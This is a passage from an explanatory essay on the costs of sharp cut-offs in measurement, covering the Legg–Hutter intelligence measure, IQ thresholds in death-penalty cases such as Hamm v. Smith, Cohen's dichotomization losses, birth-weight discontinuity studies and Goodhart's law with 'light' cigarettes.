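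IQ scores also depend on a comparison class, which the 5 kg rule eliminated for lightness. If everyone became much better at the tasks and the designers tested a new norm group, about 2.3% of it would still score below 70. A line at 70 therefore fixes roughly how many people fall below it, but not what they can do. Legg and Hutter reject IQ as a measure for machines because it is relative in this way. The performance of machines varies enormously and keeps changing, so we would learn little from a machine's rank among other machines.

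### Boring's remark and the correlations among tests

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He offered this as a narrow starting point for research, but people have often treated it as a full definition. As a definition, it applies Bridgman's operationalism to intelligence.

The history of intelligence tests counts against defining intelligence as whatever the tests measure. David Wechsler thought that Binet's tests relied too heavily on verbal skill and so underestimated some intelligent people, such as those who were deaf or did not speak the language of the test. He designed new tests that included non-verbal problems. His complaint would have made no sense if intelligence were whatever Binet's tests measured.

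A better defence of IQ tests comes from the correlations among them. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well at one kind of mental task tended to do well at others, and later psychologists found the same pattern across a wide range of tests. Many of them attribute it to a general factor, known as *g*. Legg and Hutter report that standard tests, when used properly, all measure approximately the same thing, and that people's scores are stable over time and predict academic performance well.

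These correlations make the choice of weights less important. Suppose one psychologist weights two abilities equally and another weights them 0.2 and 0.8. If the abilities are unrelated and equally spread out, the two overall scores correlate at about 0.86. If the abilities correlate at 0.6, the overall scores correlate at about 0.96, so the two psychologists will put most people in nearly the same order. When Boring's critics ask which tests count, a psychologist can reasonably answer that the choice often makes little difference.

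It still makes a difference to people like A, who are much better at one thing than another, and to people close to a cut-off. The correlations also don't prove that a single ability lies behind all the tests, just as height and weight are two quantities even though taller people tend to be heavier.

The correlations were found in humans, and machines may not show the same pattern. Legg and Hutter note that some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for a computer. A good memory for digits is some evidence of good reasoning in a person, but not in a pocket calculator.

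### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any system, without a norm group, and that would ideally be formal, objective and usable as a test. They surveyed what experts had said about human intelligence and summed it up as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns this into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

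Here π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives the agent rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate.

The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. If that program is 10 bits long, the weight is 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves it. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. The formula therefore gives every environment an exact weight, which A and B's school lacked.

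But the length of a program depends on the language we write it in. Legg and Hutter's definition uses a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many to choose from. A task that takes a short program on one may take a longer program on another.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second, and agent B earns 0.6 and 0.65.

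| Program lengths on the reference machine | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits for the first environment, 5 for the second | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| 5 bits for the first environment, 3 for the second | 0.078 | 0.100 |

A rates as more intelligent if we use one machine, and B if we use the other. In the full theory, switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. This is a well-known theorem, and it holds because a program for one machine can run on another through a translator. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of 20 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a million.

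Hutter, a co-author of the measure, also co-wrote the paper with the strongest result against it, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which shows how serious this problem is. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition when it and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that on a different machine AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any behaviour that a computer could carry out can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

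One of Leike and Hutter's constructions shows how the choice of weights can have such drastic effects. For any pattern of behaviour, however foolish, they describe an environment in which an agent that departs from it never gets any reward again. They call this going to hell. If that environment has enough weight, the best policy is to stick to the foolish behaviour unless the agent can expect almost no reward from it.

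To argue that nobody would choose such a machine in practice, we would need to know what makes a reference machine natural. Leike and Hutter call one of the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they report that attempts to define a natural one have not succeeded. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) suggests requiring that an agent acting at random score exactly one half. That would exclude some machines, but many others would meet the requirement.

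Other critics object to the weights even once we have chosen a machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments that don't. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A practical test is also hard to build because, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a computer can only approach the true score.

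Legg and Hutter's formula is far more precise than ordinary talk about intelligence, and once we fix the reference machine, nobody's opinion affects the score. But choosing the machine still means choosing between A's and B's abilities, though this is harder to notice. Adding a cut-off to the formula would not remove that choice.

### Atkins, Hall and Moore

American courts have had to use a cut-off for intelligence even though people don't agree on what intelligence is. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disabilities violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments". As the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains, the justices reasoned that such people are less blameworthy and less able to control themselves,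 so executing them does less to serve retribution or deterrence.

The Court left it to the states to decide who counts as intellectually disabled, but it referred to medical definitions with three parts. Alabama soon adopted a version of these, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor quotes in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). A prisoner must prove that he has:

- significantly subaverage intellectual functioning, which Alabama glosses as an IQ of 70 or below;
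- significant or substantial deficits in adaptive behaviour, meaning the skills of everyday life;
- a history of these problems from before the age of 18.

He must show that each of these is more likely than not.

Florida applied its line at 70 especially strictly. Unless a prisoner had scored 70 or below, its courts would not consider any other evidence that he was intellectually disabled. The prisoner in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour, writing that "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number." It found that Florida had wrongly treated the score as conclusive, when experts would have looked at other evidence, and had ignored the score's imprecision.

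The imprecision is measurement error. If someone could take an IQ test many times without getting tired or learning the answers, their scores would vary around an average, which psychologists call the true score. The standard error of measurement shows how widely the scores would vary. If someone scores 72 and the standard error is 3, we can be 68% confident that their true score is in the range 69 to 75, and 95% confident that it is in the range 66 to 78. After *Hall*, courts cannot treat a single score above 70 as decisive if its range reaches 70.

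In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the prisoner's score of 74 had a range of 69 to 79. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals had disregarded the lower part of the range because he might have been depressed during the test and had a motive to do badly. The Supreme Court held that such facts could not narrow the range, and that Texas had to consider his everyday functioning. The Texas court ruled against him again, but in 2019 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and concluded that he was intellectually disabled.

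The case also showed how much can depend on which tests count. According to the Congressional Research Service, Moore had six credited scores averaging 70.66, but the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals accepted only two, 74 and 78.

### Five scores in Hamm v. Smith

Neither *Hall* nor *Moore* explained what to do when a prisoner has several scores. Joseph Smith, sentenced to death in Alabama for a 1997 murder, had five: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. All were above 70, but the error range of the lowest extended down to 69.

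| Way of combining the scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the highest | 78 |
| Take the mean | 74.6 |
| Take the median | 74 |
| Calculate a composite, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between tests | about 73.5 |
| Take the lowest | 72 |
| Take the bottom of the lowest score's error range | 69 |

The composite is lower than the mean because it is rarer to do badly on five tests than on one. To calculate it, we add up how far each score falls below 100, which comes to 127 points, and adjust for how closely the tests agree:

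composite = 100 − 127 / √(5 + 20 × 0.9) ≈ 73.5

The 5 is the number of tests, and the 20 is the number of ordered pairs of different tests. If the tests correlated perfectly, the composite would equal the mean of the five scores. The less they correlate, the more unusual it is to do badly on all of them, and the lower the composite becomes.

The correlation assumed between Smith's tests can determine whether the composite's range extends below 70. Suppose each test had a standard error of 3 and the errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.9, the composite's 95% range would be about 70.7 to 76.3. With a correlation of 0.8, the composite would be about 72.3 and its range about 69.4 to 75.2. These figures are illustrations, because no expert in the case calculated a composite.

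The choice of confidence level can also matter. Smith scored 74 on the test that Alabama's expert gave him. The 90% range for that score was 71 to 78, but the 95% range was 70 to 79, which reaches the line at 70. In *Hall*, the Supreme Court did not specify which level courts should use.

The federal district court heard three experts. Alabama's expert, King, noted that Smith's results on different parts of the test were uneven, like A's, and thought this suggested a learning disability rather than an intellectual disability. Smith's two experts thought that his scores, together with his everyday difficulties, were consistent with intellectual disability. The judge called it a "close case" and in 2021, after considering evidence about Smith's schooling and daily life, found him intellectually disabled and so ineligible for execution.

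A federal appeals court agreed. In 2024 the Supreme Court set that decision aside and asked whether the appeals court had relied only on the figure of 69 or had looked at the evidence as a whole. The appeals court answered that its approach was "holistic". The Supreme Court then agreed to decide how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several scores, but on 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case by 5 votes to 4 without answering. The dismissal left the ruling in Smith's favour in place and, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability Geography and a Life or Death Decision* (2026) notes, left the question with the states.

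### Sotomayor's case for looking at everything

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the dismissal. The other three justices in the majority gave no reasons. Part of Sotomayor's argument was procedural. Alabama had not told the lower courts that they must combine the scores by any particular method, and none of the experts had done so. All the parties agreed that the Constitution did not require a single formula. She knew of no state legislature, state court or federal appeals court that had adopted Alabama's proposed rule, and she saw no sign that lower courts disagreed.

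She also thought specialists were better placed than the Supreme Court to choose among methods. Specialists disagree, for example, about whether to give more weight to high scores. Some argue that higher scores are more accurate because anxiety, poor sleep or lack of effort can lower a score, but nothing comparable can raise it. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities told the Court that when several scores are all far below average, the person's true score may be even lower.

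The association attributed this to regression to the mean, which is puzzling because that effect usually works in the opposite direction. A very low score is probably due in part to bad luck, so the true score is usually a little closer to 100. The composite better supports the association's conclusion, since five low scores together are rarer than one. The dispute supports Sotomayor's point that judges could easily make mistakes here.

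Sotomayor mainly argued that the district court had done what *Hall* and *Moore* required. In both cases, the scores the courts had accepted for the prisoner included several above 70 and none below it, yet the Supreme Court still required the courts to consider other evidence. A handbook from the American Psychological Association likewise advises clinicians to look at the error range for each score and interpret all the scores together using clinical judgement. In Sotomayor's view, a person with an IQ above 70 can have such severe problems in daily life that he functions like someone with a lower score, and the judge who heard the witnesses was in the best position to decide whether Smith was such a person.

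### Alito's case for workable rules

Justice Samuel Alito argued that the Court should have used the case to guide lower courts. Justice Clarence Thomas joined his whole opinion. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined most of it, but not the part in which Alito criticised the lower courts' analysis of Smith's scores.

Alito began with the purpose of *Atkins*, which in 2002 replaced juries' case-by-case weighing of a defendant's intellectual disability with a rule that protected a whole category of people. He argued that such a rule needs a clear way to decide who belongs to the category. He read *Hall* as allowing states to require an IQ of 70 or below, so long as they account for measurement error.

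Alito then described three acceptable ways of handling several scores. A court could use a composite score with its own error range. If it lacked the statistics for that, it could use the median, provided the 95% ranges of all the scores overlapped. Or an expert could judge where the scores cluster. He did not insist on any one of these methods, but he thought that if a court used a sound method and found an IQ above 70, it could reject the claim on that ground alone.

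Alito objected on statistical grounds to relying on 69, the bottom of the error range for Smith's lowest score. The true score is more likely to be near the middle of an error range than at its edge, and Smith had to prove that his IQ was 70 or below, not just that it could be. Alito imagined a defendant who took 12 tests and scored 100 on five of them, in the 90s on five, in the 80s on one and 71 on the last. If the bottom of the lowest range were enough to satisfy the IQ requirement, a court would have to ignore the 11 higher scores because of the 71.

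Alito also objected to using evidence about Smith's daily life to conclude that his IQ was lower than his scores suggested. *Moore* had forbidden Texas to use facts about a prisoner to place his true score in the upper part of the range. Alito argued that, by the same reasoning, a court could not use Smith's trouble with shopping or his lack of a bank account to place his score in the lower part.

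Alito warned that without clear rules, the outcome would depend on which expert a judge believed. The lower courts had said the outcome of this case largely did. He thought such unpredictability was unacceptable when a defendant's life was at stake. He also thought details such as whether someone cooked his own food had less to do with blame and punishment than the questions juries had considered before *Atkins*.

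Sotomayor replied that one of his own methods relies on an expert's judgement about where the scores cluster, so it would not end disputes between experts. That is a fair objection to the third method, but a weaker one to the median, which anyone can check. In a separate dissent, Thomas went much further than Alito and called for the Court to overrule *Atkins*.

### The score and the condition

Alito has the stronger argument if the question is whether Smith's true score was 70 or below. If errors follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, a single score of 72 with a standard error of 3 leaves about a one in four chance that the true score is 70 or below. Five scores averaging 74.6 make that much less likely. The Court gave the main reason for caution in *Hall*. If every test has the same flaw, a person can repeatedly get similar wrong scores, and more tests will not correct the error.

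But a true score is not quite the same as the ability that the tests are meant to measure. Alito says that there is no "real" IQ, because the scale is a mathematical construct. By a "true" IQ he means the average score that a person would get over many independent tests. An IQ score is therefore a proxy for a person's intellectual functioning, and even a perfectly accurate score might not represent that functioning well.

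Sotomayor's argument is strongest on this second question. Even if we knew that Smith's true score was exactly 74, we could still ask whether someone with that score and his difficulties in everyday life has the condition that made the Court think executing such people was wrong. Alito would answer that Alabama requires an IQ of 70 or below, so 74 is too high. Sotomayor would treat the 74 as one piece of evidence among others.

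A state that wants to follow Alito can adopt the median, or a composite with a stated confidence level and correlation. Its courts will then agree more often about who meets the IQ requirement, but its legislators would still have to decide whether the result should determine the case of someone who scores 71 and cannot look after himself.

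## What is lost at the line

Even a carefully chosen cut-off discards information, turns small measurement errors into wrong classifications and separates people who hardly differ. It also gives people a reason to aim at the number instead of what it stands for.

### What a label leaves out

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether commuters who carry heavier bags have more back pain. She weighs each bag but writes down only whether it is light, meaning under 5 kg. In her records, a 4.9 kg bag is the same as a 1 kg bag and differs from a 5 kg bag as much as any two bags can differ.

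The psychologist Jacob Cohen worked out how much a study loses in this way in *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983). He used the correlation between two quantities, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely they rise and fall together. The square of the correlation is the explained variance, the share of the variation in one quantity that we can predict from the other.

To derive his result, let X be the weight of a bag and Y its owner's back pain, each measured in standard deviations above or below its average. Assume that X and Y jointly follow a bell curve with correlation r. Let D be 1 for bags above the cut-off c and 0 for the rest, and let p be the share of bags above c.

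1. Among people whose bags have weight X, the average back pain is rX.
2. The average weight of the bags above the cut-off is φ(c)/p, where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c.
3. So the average back pain of their owners is rφ(c)/p.
4. D × Y equals Y for these people and 0 for everyone else, so its average over the whole group is p × rφ(c)/p, or rφ(c). Since Y averages 0, this is the covariance of D and Y.
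5. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. For Y that is 1, and for D it is √(p(1 − p)).

The correlation that remains after the cut is therefore

r × φ(c) / √(p(1 − p))

If the cut-off is at the median, φ(c) is 1/√(2π) and the square root is ½. The multiplier is then √(2/π), or about 0.80. Its square is about 0.64, so the researcher keeps only 64% of the explained variance, even though the median is the best place for the line. The table applies the same formula to other cut-offs.

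| Position of the line | Correlation multiplied by | Explained variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.5 standard deviations from the average | 0.76 | 58% |
| 1 standard deviation from the average | 0.66 | 44% |
| Top tenth | 0.58 | 34% |
| 1.5 standard deviations from the average | 0.52 | 27% |
| 2 standard deviations from the average | 0.36 | 13% |

An IQ of 70 is two standard deviations below the average. Assuming the same bell curves, a researcher who recorded only whether each person in the general population scored below 70 would lose about 87% of the variance that the full scores could have explained.

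Cohen also expressed the loss in numbers of people. With a correlation of 0.3 and 80 people, a study has a 78% chance of detecting the relationship at the usual significance level. Splitting one variable at the average lowers the chance to 57%, the same as a study of 50 people with the full measurements, so it in effect discards 30 of the 80 cases. To have an 80% chance, the researchers would need 133 people with the split and 84 without it. Splitting both variables at their averages is equivalent to discarding about 60% of the cases.

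Some researchers had defended splitting their scales at a cut-off by arguing that the scales were too crude to justify finer distinctions. Cohen called this a misconception, because splitting a crude scale keeps its existing errors and adds another by treating everyone on the same side as equal. The split would lose information even if every measurement were perfect.

Cohen's figures depend on the bell curves. He thought that in real data the multipliers might be between 1% and 15% higher, which still leaves a substantial loss. In unusual cases, a cut loses nothing. If back pain were the same for all bags under 5 kg and jumped to a higher level at exactly 5 kg, the researcher could predict back pain as well from the label as from the weight. The steel cable that snaps at a certain load is a similar case. Cohen thought such patterns were uncommon in the behavioural sciences, and that a researcher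 who suspects one should fit a curve to the full measurements.

Statisticians have repeated this advice ever since, which suggests that many researchers ignore it. Nineteen years after Cohen's paper, MacCallum, Zhang and their co-authors (2002) documented how common such splits still were in social, developmental and clinical psychology. Evans (2024), in *Dichotomisation (1)*, uses simulation to show the loss again and mentions the habit of converting patients' scores into "clinical" and "normal". In medicine, *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* says that grouping can help to present data in tables but is unnecessary for the analysis. One model predicted how patients with a liver disease would fare from their level of bilirubin, a pigment in the blood. It explained 31% more of the variation when it used the actual levels than when it used a split at the median.

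Royston and Altman warn of two further problems. First, a cut-off may not fully adjust for a background difference such as age. If researchers divide patients only into over and under 60, one treatment group may still contain more 85-year-olds and the other more 61-year-olds, and the effect of age will look like an effect of the treatment. Second, if researchers try many cut-offs and keep the one that gives the most impressive result, that cut-off partly reflects chance, and the result will tend to shrink in the next set of patients.

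A finer scale would reduce the loss, even with only a few groups. If the researcher sorted bags into three equal groups and gave each group its average weight, she would keep 79% of the explained variance. Four groups would keep 86% and ten would keep 96%. Adding a margin that only moves the line doesn't help, because the loss grows as the line moves away from the middle. A second measure, such as how far people walk, might help predict back pain, but it makes sense to record the weights she already has first. An airline clerk may need a yes or no at the desk, but the computer can still store the weight in kilograms.

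### Wrong verdicts near the cut-off

A scale that is slightly wrong about every bag does little harm if we only want a rough idea of their weights. But if we use a cut-off to decide which bags are light, the same small error can reverse the verdict on a bag near the cut-off.

Suppose an airline treats a bag as light if its scale reads less than 5.0 kg. The scale's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 kg. A bag that really weighs 4.9 kg is half a standard deviation below the line, so it will read 5.0 kg or more about 31% of the time. For a bag of true weight w below the line,

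probability of a wrong verdict = 1 − Φ((5 − w) / 0.2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z standard deviations above its average.

| True weight | Chance of reading 5.0 kg or more |
|---|---|
| 4.99 kg | 48% |
| 4.9 kg | 31% |
| 4.8 kg | 16% |
| 4.7 kg | 6.7% |
| 4.6 kg | 2.3% |
| 4.5 kg | 0.6% |
| 4.4 kg | 0.1% |

The scale misclassifies bags above the line at the same rates, so a 5.1 kg bag passes as light 31% of the time. The scale is no better than chance at the line, but it is almost always right half a kilogram away.

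The number of bags the airline misjudges depends on how many weigh close to 5 kg. If 1,000 bags are spread evenly between 3 kg and 8 kg, the airline will misjudge about 32 of them, and about 25 of those will be within 0.2 kg of the limit. The overall error rate is about 3%, but the rate for bags that weigh 4.9 kg is much higher. If passengers pack to just under the limit, as one would expect, many more bags will be in the range where the scale is unreliable.

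A more precise scale reduces these mistakes. If the standard deviation is 0.1 kg, the 4.9 kg bag is one standard deviation from the line and the chance of a wrong verdict falls from 31% to 16%. Averaging four readings from the old scale would work equally well, provided their errors are independent. Averaging would not help if the scale always read 0.2 kg too high. Showing more decimal places would not help either.

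A margin protects people on one side of the line but causes more errors on the other. If the airline charges only when the reading is 5.4 kg or more, a 5.0 kg bag has a 2.3% chance of a charge. But a 5.3 kg bag, which the airline meant to charge for, goes uncharged 69% of the time. This trade-off is worthwhile if wrongly charging a passenger is much worse than letting a heavy bag through. The error ranges that courts put around IQ scores are a margin of this kind, since wrongly executing someone is worse than wrongly sparing him.

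The airline could do better by using its margin to decide which bags to reweigh, sending every bag that reads between 4.6 kg and 5.4 kg to a more accurate scale. Only 0.6% of 4.9 kg bags would then be charged based on the first reading alone, and the airline would not have to buy an accurate scale for every desk.

### Newborns on either side of 1,500 g

Even if every measurement were perfect, a 4.99 kg bag would count as light and a 5.00 kg bag would not. This matters little for bags, but doctors use a similar cut-off for newborn babies. A baby who weighs less than 1,500 g has "very low birth weight", and hospitals consider this when they decide how much care to give, either through formal protocols or as a rule of thumb.

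On average, a baby of 1,510 g should be only very slightly healthier than one of 1,490 g. If the lighter babies do better, the most likely explanation is that they received more intensive care because they fell below the cut-off. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. They fit one trend to the cases just below a cut-off and another to those just above, and measure the gap between the two trends at the cut-off.

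In *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2010), Almond, Doyle and colleagues used records of American births between 1983 and 2002 to compare babies just above and just below 1,500 g. Their main comparison covered about 202,000 babies within 85 g of that line. About 5.5% of those just above it died within a year. The rate was about one percentage point lower just below it, even though the risk of death generally falls as birth weight rises.

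The researchers also looked at hospital records from five states. Care cost about $40,000 on average for babies just above the line and about $4,000 more for babies just below it. The lighter babies were also more likely to receive certain treatments. If the extra spending explains the whole difference in deaths, it saved one life for about every $550,000, in 2006 dollars. On this evidence, some babies died because they were a few grams too heavy to count as very light.

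Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010) doubted that babies on the two sides of the line were alike in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*. Hospitals weighed babies with varying precision. Modern scales for newborns show weights to the nearest 1, 2 or 5 g, but some mechanical baby scales go only to the nearest 200 g, and many American hospitals recorded weights in ounces. As a result, the recorded weights cluster heavily at round numbers.

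The babies in these heaps were less healthy than others of nearly the same weight. They scored worse on the Apgar test, which doctors use to check a newborn's condition, and were more likely to die. Their mothers also more often had little education. Hospitals with less money probably had cheaper scales. A paediatric specialist also told the researchers that staff often stabilise a baby in danger before weighing it.

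Recorded birth weights heap at 1,500 g because it is a round number, and a baby recorded at exactly 1,500 g does not count as having very low birth weight. Another heap lies just above the line at 53 ounces, which is 1,503 g. Both heaps add sicker babies to the heavier side, so the babies on the lighter side would look healthier by comparison even if their extra care did nothing.

To test this, Barreca and colleagues repeated the analysis at every multiple of 100 g from 1,000 g to 3,000 g. Most of these weights have no medical significance, so there should be no gap in deaths at them. Yet at nearly every one, the babies just below the line seemed to do better, and the gap at 1,500 g did not stand out. When they looked only at babies within 30 g of each line, all 84 estimates, for four measures of mortality at 21 weights, showed lower mortality just below the line.

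They then left out the babies in the heaps.

| Births included | Estimated change in one-year mortality just below 1,500 g | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 202,078 | −0.95 percentage points | 0.47 |
| 198,534, without multiples of 100 g | −0.54 | 0.31 |
| 53,974, without multiples of 100 g or whole ounces | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Barreca and colleagues concluded in this discussion paper that the classification had no effect on mortality. The last row does not support so strong a conclusion. With a standard error of 0.50, the 95% range runs from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of about one, so it just includes the original estimate. By leaving out nearly three-quarters of the births, they removed the suspect cases but also lost most of their ability to detect a real effect. *Saving Babies?* (2011), their published comment, claims only that the estimates' sensitivity to babies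 very close to the line weakens confidence in the original result.

Almond, Doyle and colleagues replied in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2011) that they still preferred to keep the babies near the line. They reported that the estimated benefit shrinks without them but remains large. They had found the effect mainly in hospitals they classed as low-quality, and there the estimates were similar with or without those babies.

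Evidence from Chile and Norway gives them some support. *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement* (Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson, 2013) studied the same birth-weight line in both countries and found that children who received extra care had lower mortality and, later, higher test scores. American record-keeping cannot explain those results. But heaps of unusual cases can mislead researchers in any country, as *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs* (Barreca, Lindo and Waddell, 2016) confirmed with simulated data.

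The size of the effect on American deaths is therefore uncertain. The difference in care is less doubtful, because if sicker babies were clustered just above 1,500 g, one would expect care on that side to cost more, and it cost less. Hospitals seem to have treated nearly identical babies differently because of the line.

A more accurate scale would not have prevented this. It would have put more babies on the correct side of 1,500 g, but those just above and just below the line would still have been alike. Adding a margin by raising the line to 1,600 g would create the same gap there. Doctors could also consider how premature a baby is and how well it is breathing, and so give a sick baby of 1,510 g care that it would not qualify for by weight alone. They could increase monitoring gradually as weight falls, so that a difference of 20 g would never matter much.

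### Kolber on smooth and bumpy laws

The legal scholar Adam Kolber recommends this gradual approach for the law. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he calls the relationship between an input and an output "smooth" when a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output. A dimmer switch is smooth because the light brightens gradually as someone turns the knob. An ordinary light switch is "bumpy" because nothing happens until the switch reaches a certain point, and then the light comes fully on.

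Criminal law has many bumpy relationships. A defendant whose conduct was barely bad enough to be a crime can go to prison, while someone who behaved almost identically goes unpunished. Eisenberg describes this general problem in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*. We expect punishments to be proportionate, yet a minuscule change in harm or culpability may drastically change the punishment. Kolber argues that most leading theories of punishment call for smoothness in what matters most to them. For example, if people deserve punishment in proportion to their culpability, someone very slightly more culpable deserves very slightly more punishment.

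Kolber accepts that the law must draw lines. He argues that less could depend on them, because a judge can choose a punishment anywhere along a range and give a light one to somebody who barely crossed the line into crime.

Suppose, for example, that an airline charges $50 for any bag that reads 5 kg or more. With the imperfect scale described above, the owner of a 4.9 kg bag has a 31% chance of being charged $50 she does not owe, so she overpays by about $15 on average. If the airline instead charges $10 for each kilogram above 5 kg, in proportion, a reading of 5.1 kg costs her only $1, and she overpays by about 40 cents on average. With the same line and the same scale, the proportional fee reduces the harm from measurement error and is nearly the same for bags just above and just below 5 kg, as it should be.

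In a later article, *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2020) criticises scholars who argue about how to classify conduct without making clear what should follow from the classification. This makes it hard to tell whether they really disagree. Two lawyers might dispute whether a killing was murder or manslaughter while agreeing about how long the killer should spend in prison. The travellers arguing over the 6 kg bag may be in the same position.

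Smoothing requires a measurable input that comes in degrees. Weight meets that condition, but culpability has no unit, and two judges trying to match a sentence to a defendant's exact degree of blame may choose different sentences. Some outcomes also don't come in degrees. A state either executes a prisoner or doesn't, however close his IQ is to 70. In such cases, a second measure, like the evidence about everyday functioning in *Hall* and *Moore*, is the better way to keep one or two IQ points from deciding the outcome.

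### Goodhart's law and "light" cigarettes

People who know the rule may also change what they do. A passenger whose bag weighs 5.2 kg can move a book into her coat pocket, and the bag then counts as light although the aircraft carries the same load. Companies have similarly designed computer chips to fall just under American export limits.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, when writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

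The law holds because a proxy and the thing it stands for usually go together only under certain conditions. Bag weight is a good guide to what passengers bring on board as long as they carry their belongings in their bags. A fee gives them a reason to reduce the bag's weight in the easiest way, which may leave the total weight they bring on board unchanged. The measured weight then falls without the improvement it used to indicate.

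"Light" cigarettes are a well-documented example. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission used a standard method to measure tar, the sticky residue in smoke that contains many of its cancer-causing chemicals. A machine took a two-second, 35 ml puff every minute until the cigarette burned down to a set length, and technicians measured the tar left on a filter pad. No American regulation defined "light" for cigarettes, but companies generally used it for brands that tested at roughly 15 mg of tar or less.

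Manufacturers lowered the readings partly by making tiny holes in the paper around the filter. When the machine drew on the cigarette, air entered through the holes and diluted the smoke. Some manufacturers also used paper that burned faster, so the machine took fewer puffs. The sales-weighted average machine reading fell from about 37 mg of tar in the mid-1950s to about 12 mg in the late 1990s.

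Smokers do not smoke the way the machine does. Most are addicted to nicotine, so when a cigarette delivers less of it, they tend to compensate by taking bigger or more frequent puffs or smoking more cigarettes. They may also cover some of the holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing the holes are there. As a result, they take in more tar along with the extra nicotine.

An invented example shows how easily this can cancel the effect of the holes. Suppose the tar a person takes in depends only on how much undiluted smoke they draw.

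| | Size of each of 10 puffs | Share that is air from the holes | Undiluted smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, ordinary cigarette | 35 ml | None | 350 ml |
| Machine, "light" cigarette | 35 ml | Half | 175 ml |
| Smoker who covers half the holes of a "light" cigarette | 50 ml | A quarter | 375 ml |

The machine draws half as much tar from the light cigarette as from the ordinary one, but this smoker gets slightly more from the light cigarette than the machine drew from the ordinary one.

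In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence in its Monograph 13, *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine*. It concluded that the machine readings gave smokers no meaningful information about how much tar and nicotine they would take in. It found no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design between 1950 and the mid-1980s had importantly reduced the disease caused by smoking. It also judged that marketing low-yield brands as less risky was deceptive, and noted that many people had switched to them out of concern for their health.

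Some earlier studies had instead reported less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or lower-tar brands. The monograph gave reason to distrust these results, because many of the studies compared only people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. Someone who switches to a low-tar brand may smoke more cigarettes to compensate, and such a comparison leaves out the harm from the extra cigarettes. People who choose low-tar brands may also differ from other smokers in ways that affect their health.

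Any laboratory could follow the machine's procedure and get nearly the same result. But the readings were a poor guide to what smokers inhaled, and they became worse as manufacturers designed cigarettes that did well on the test.

A finer scale would not have solved this. A packet labelled "7.3 mg" instead of "light" would have given a more exact number, but still a misleading one. Adding a margin by lowering the limit from 15 mg to 12 mg would not have solved it either, since a company could add more holes. Finer grading does help when people are trying to get just past a line. Under the $50 fee, a passenger with a 5.1 kg bag can save $50 by moving a small book into her pocket, whereas under the graded fee she saves $1 and may not bother. But someone with 2 kg of books to hide would still save up to $20 under the graded fee.

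The best remedy is a second measure that people can't improve by the same trick. An airline can weigh passengers together with their bags. For cigarettes, researchers can measure how much nicotine smokers absorbed by testing their blood or saliva for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Canada added a more intensive machine test, with 55 ml puffs every 30 seconds and the ventilation holes blocked, so that ventilation can't lower the reading. But no machine setting can reproduce how every person smokes, and a company rewarded for doing well on the new test would have a reason to look for its weaknesses too.

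The Federal Trade Commission withdrew its support for the old method in 2008. The following year Congress banned cigarette companies from describing their products as "light", "mild" or "low" without the FDA's permission.

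## When a vague standard works better than an exact rule, and when it does not

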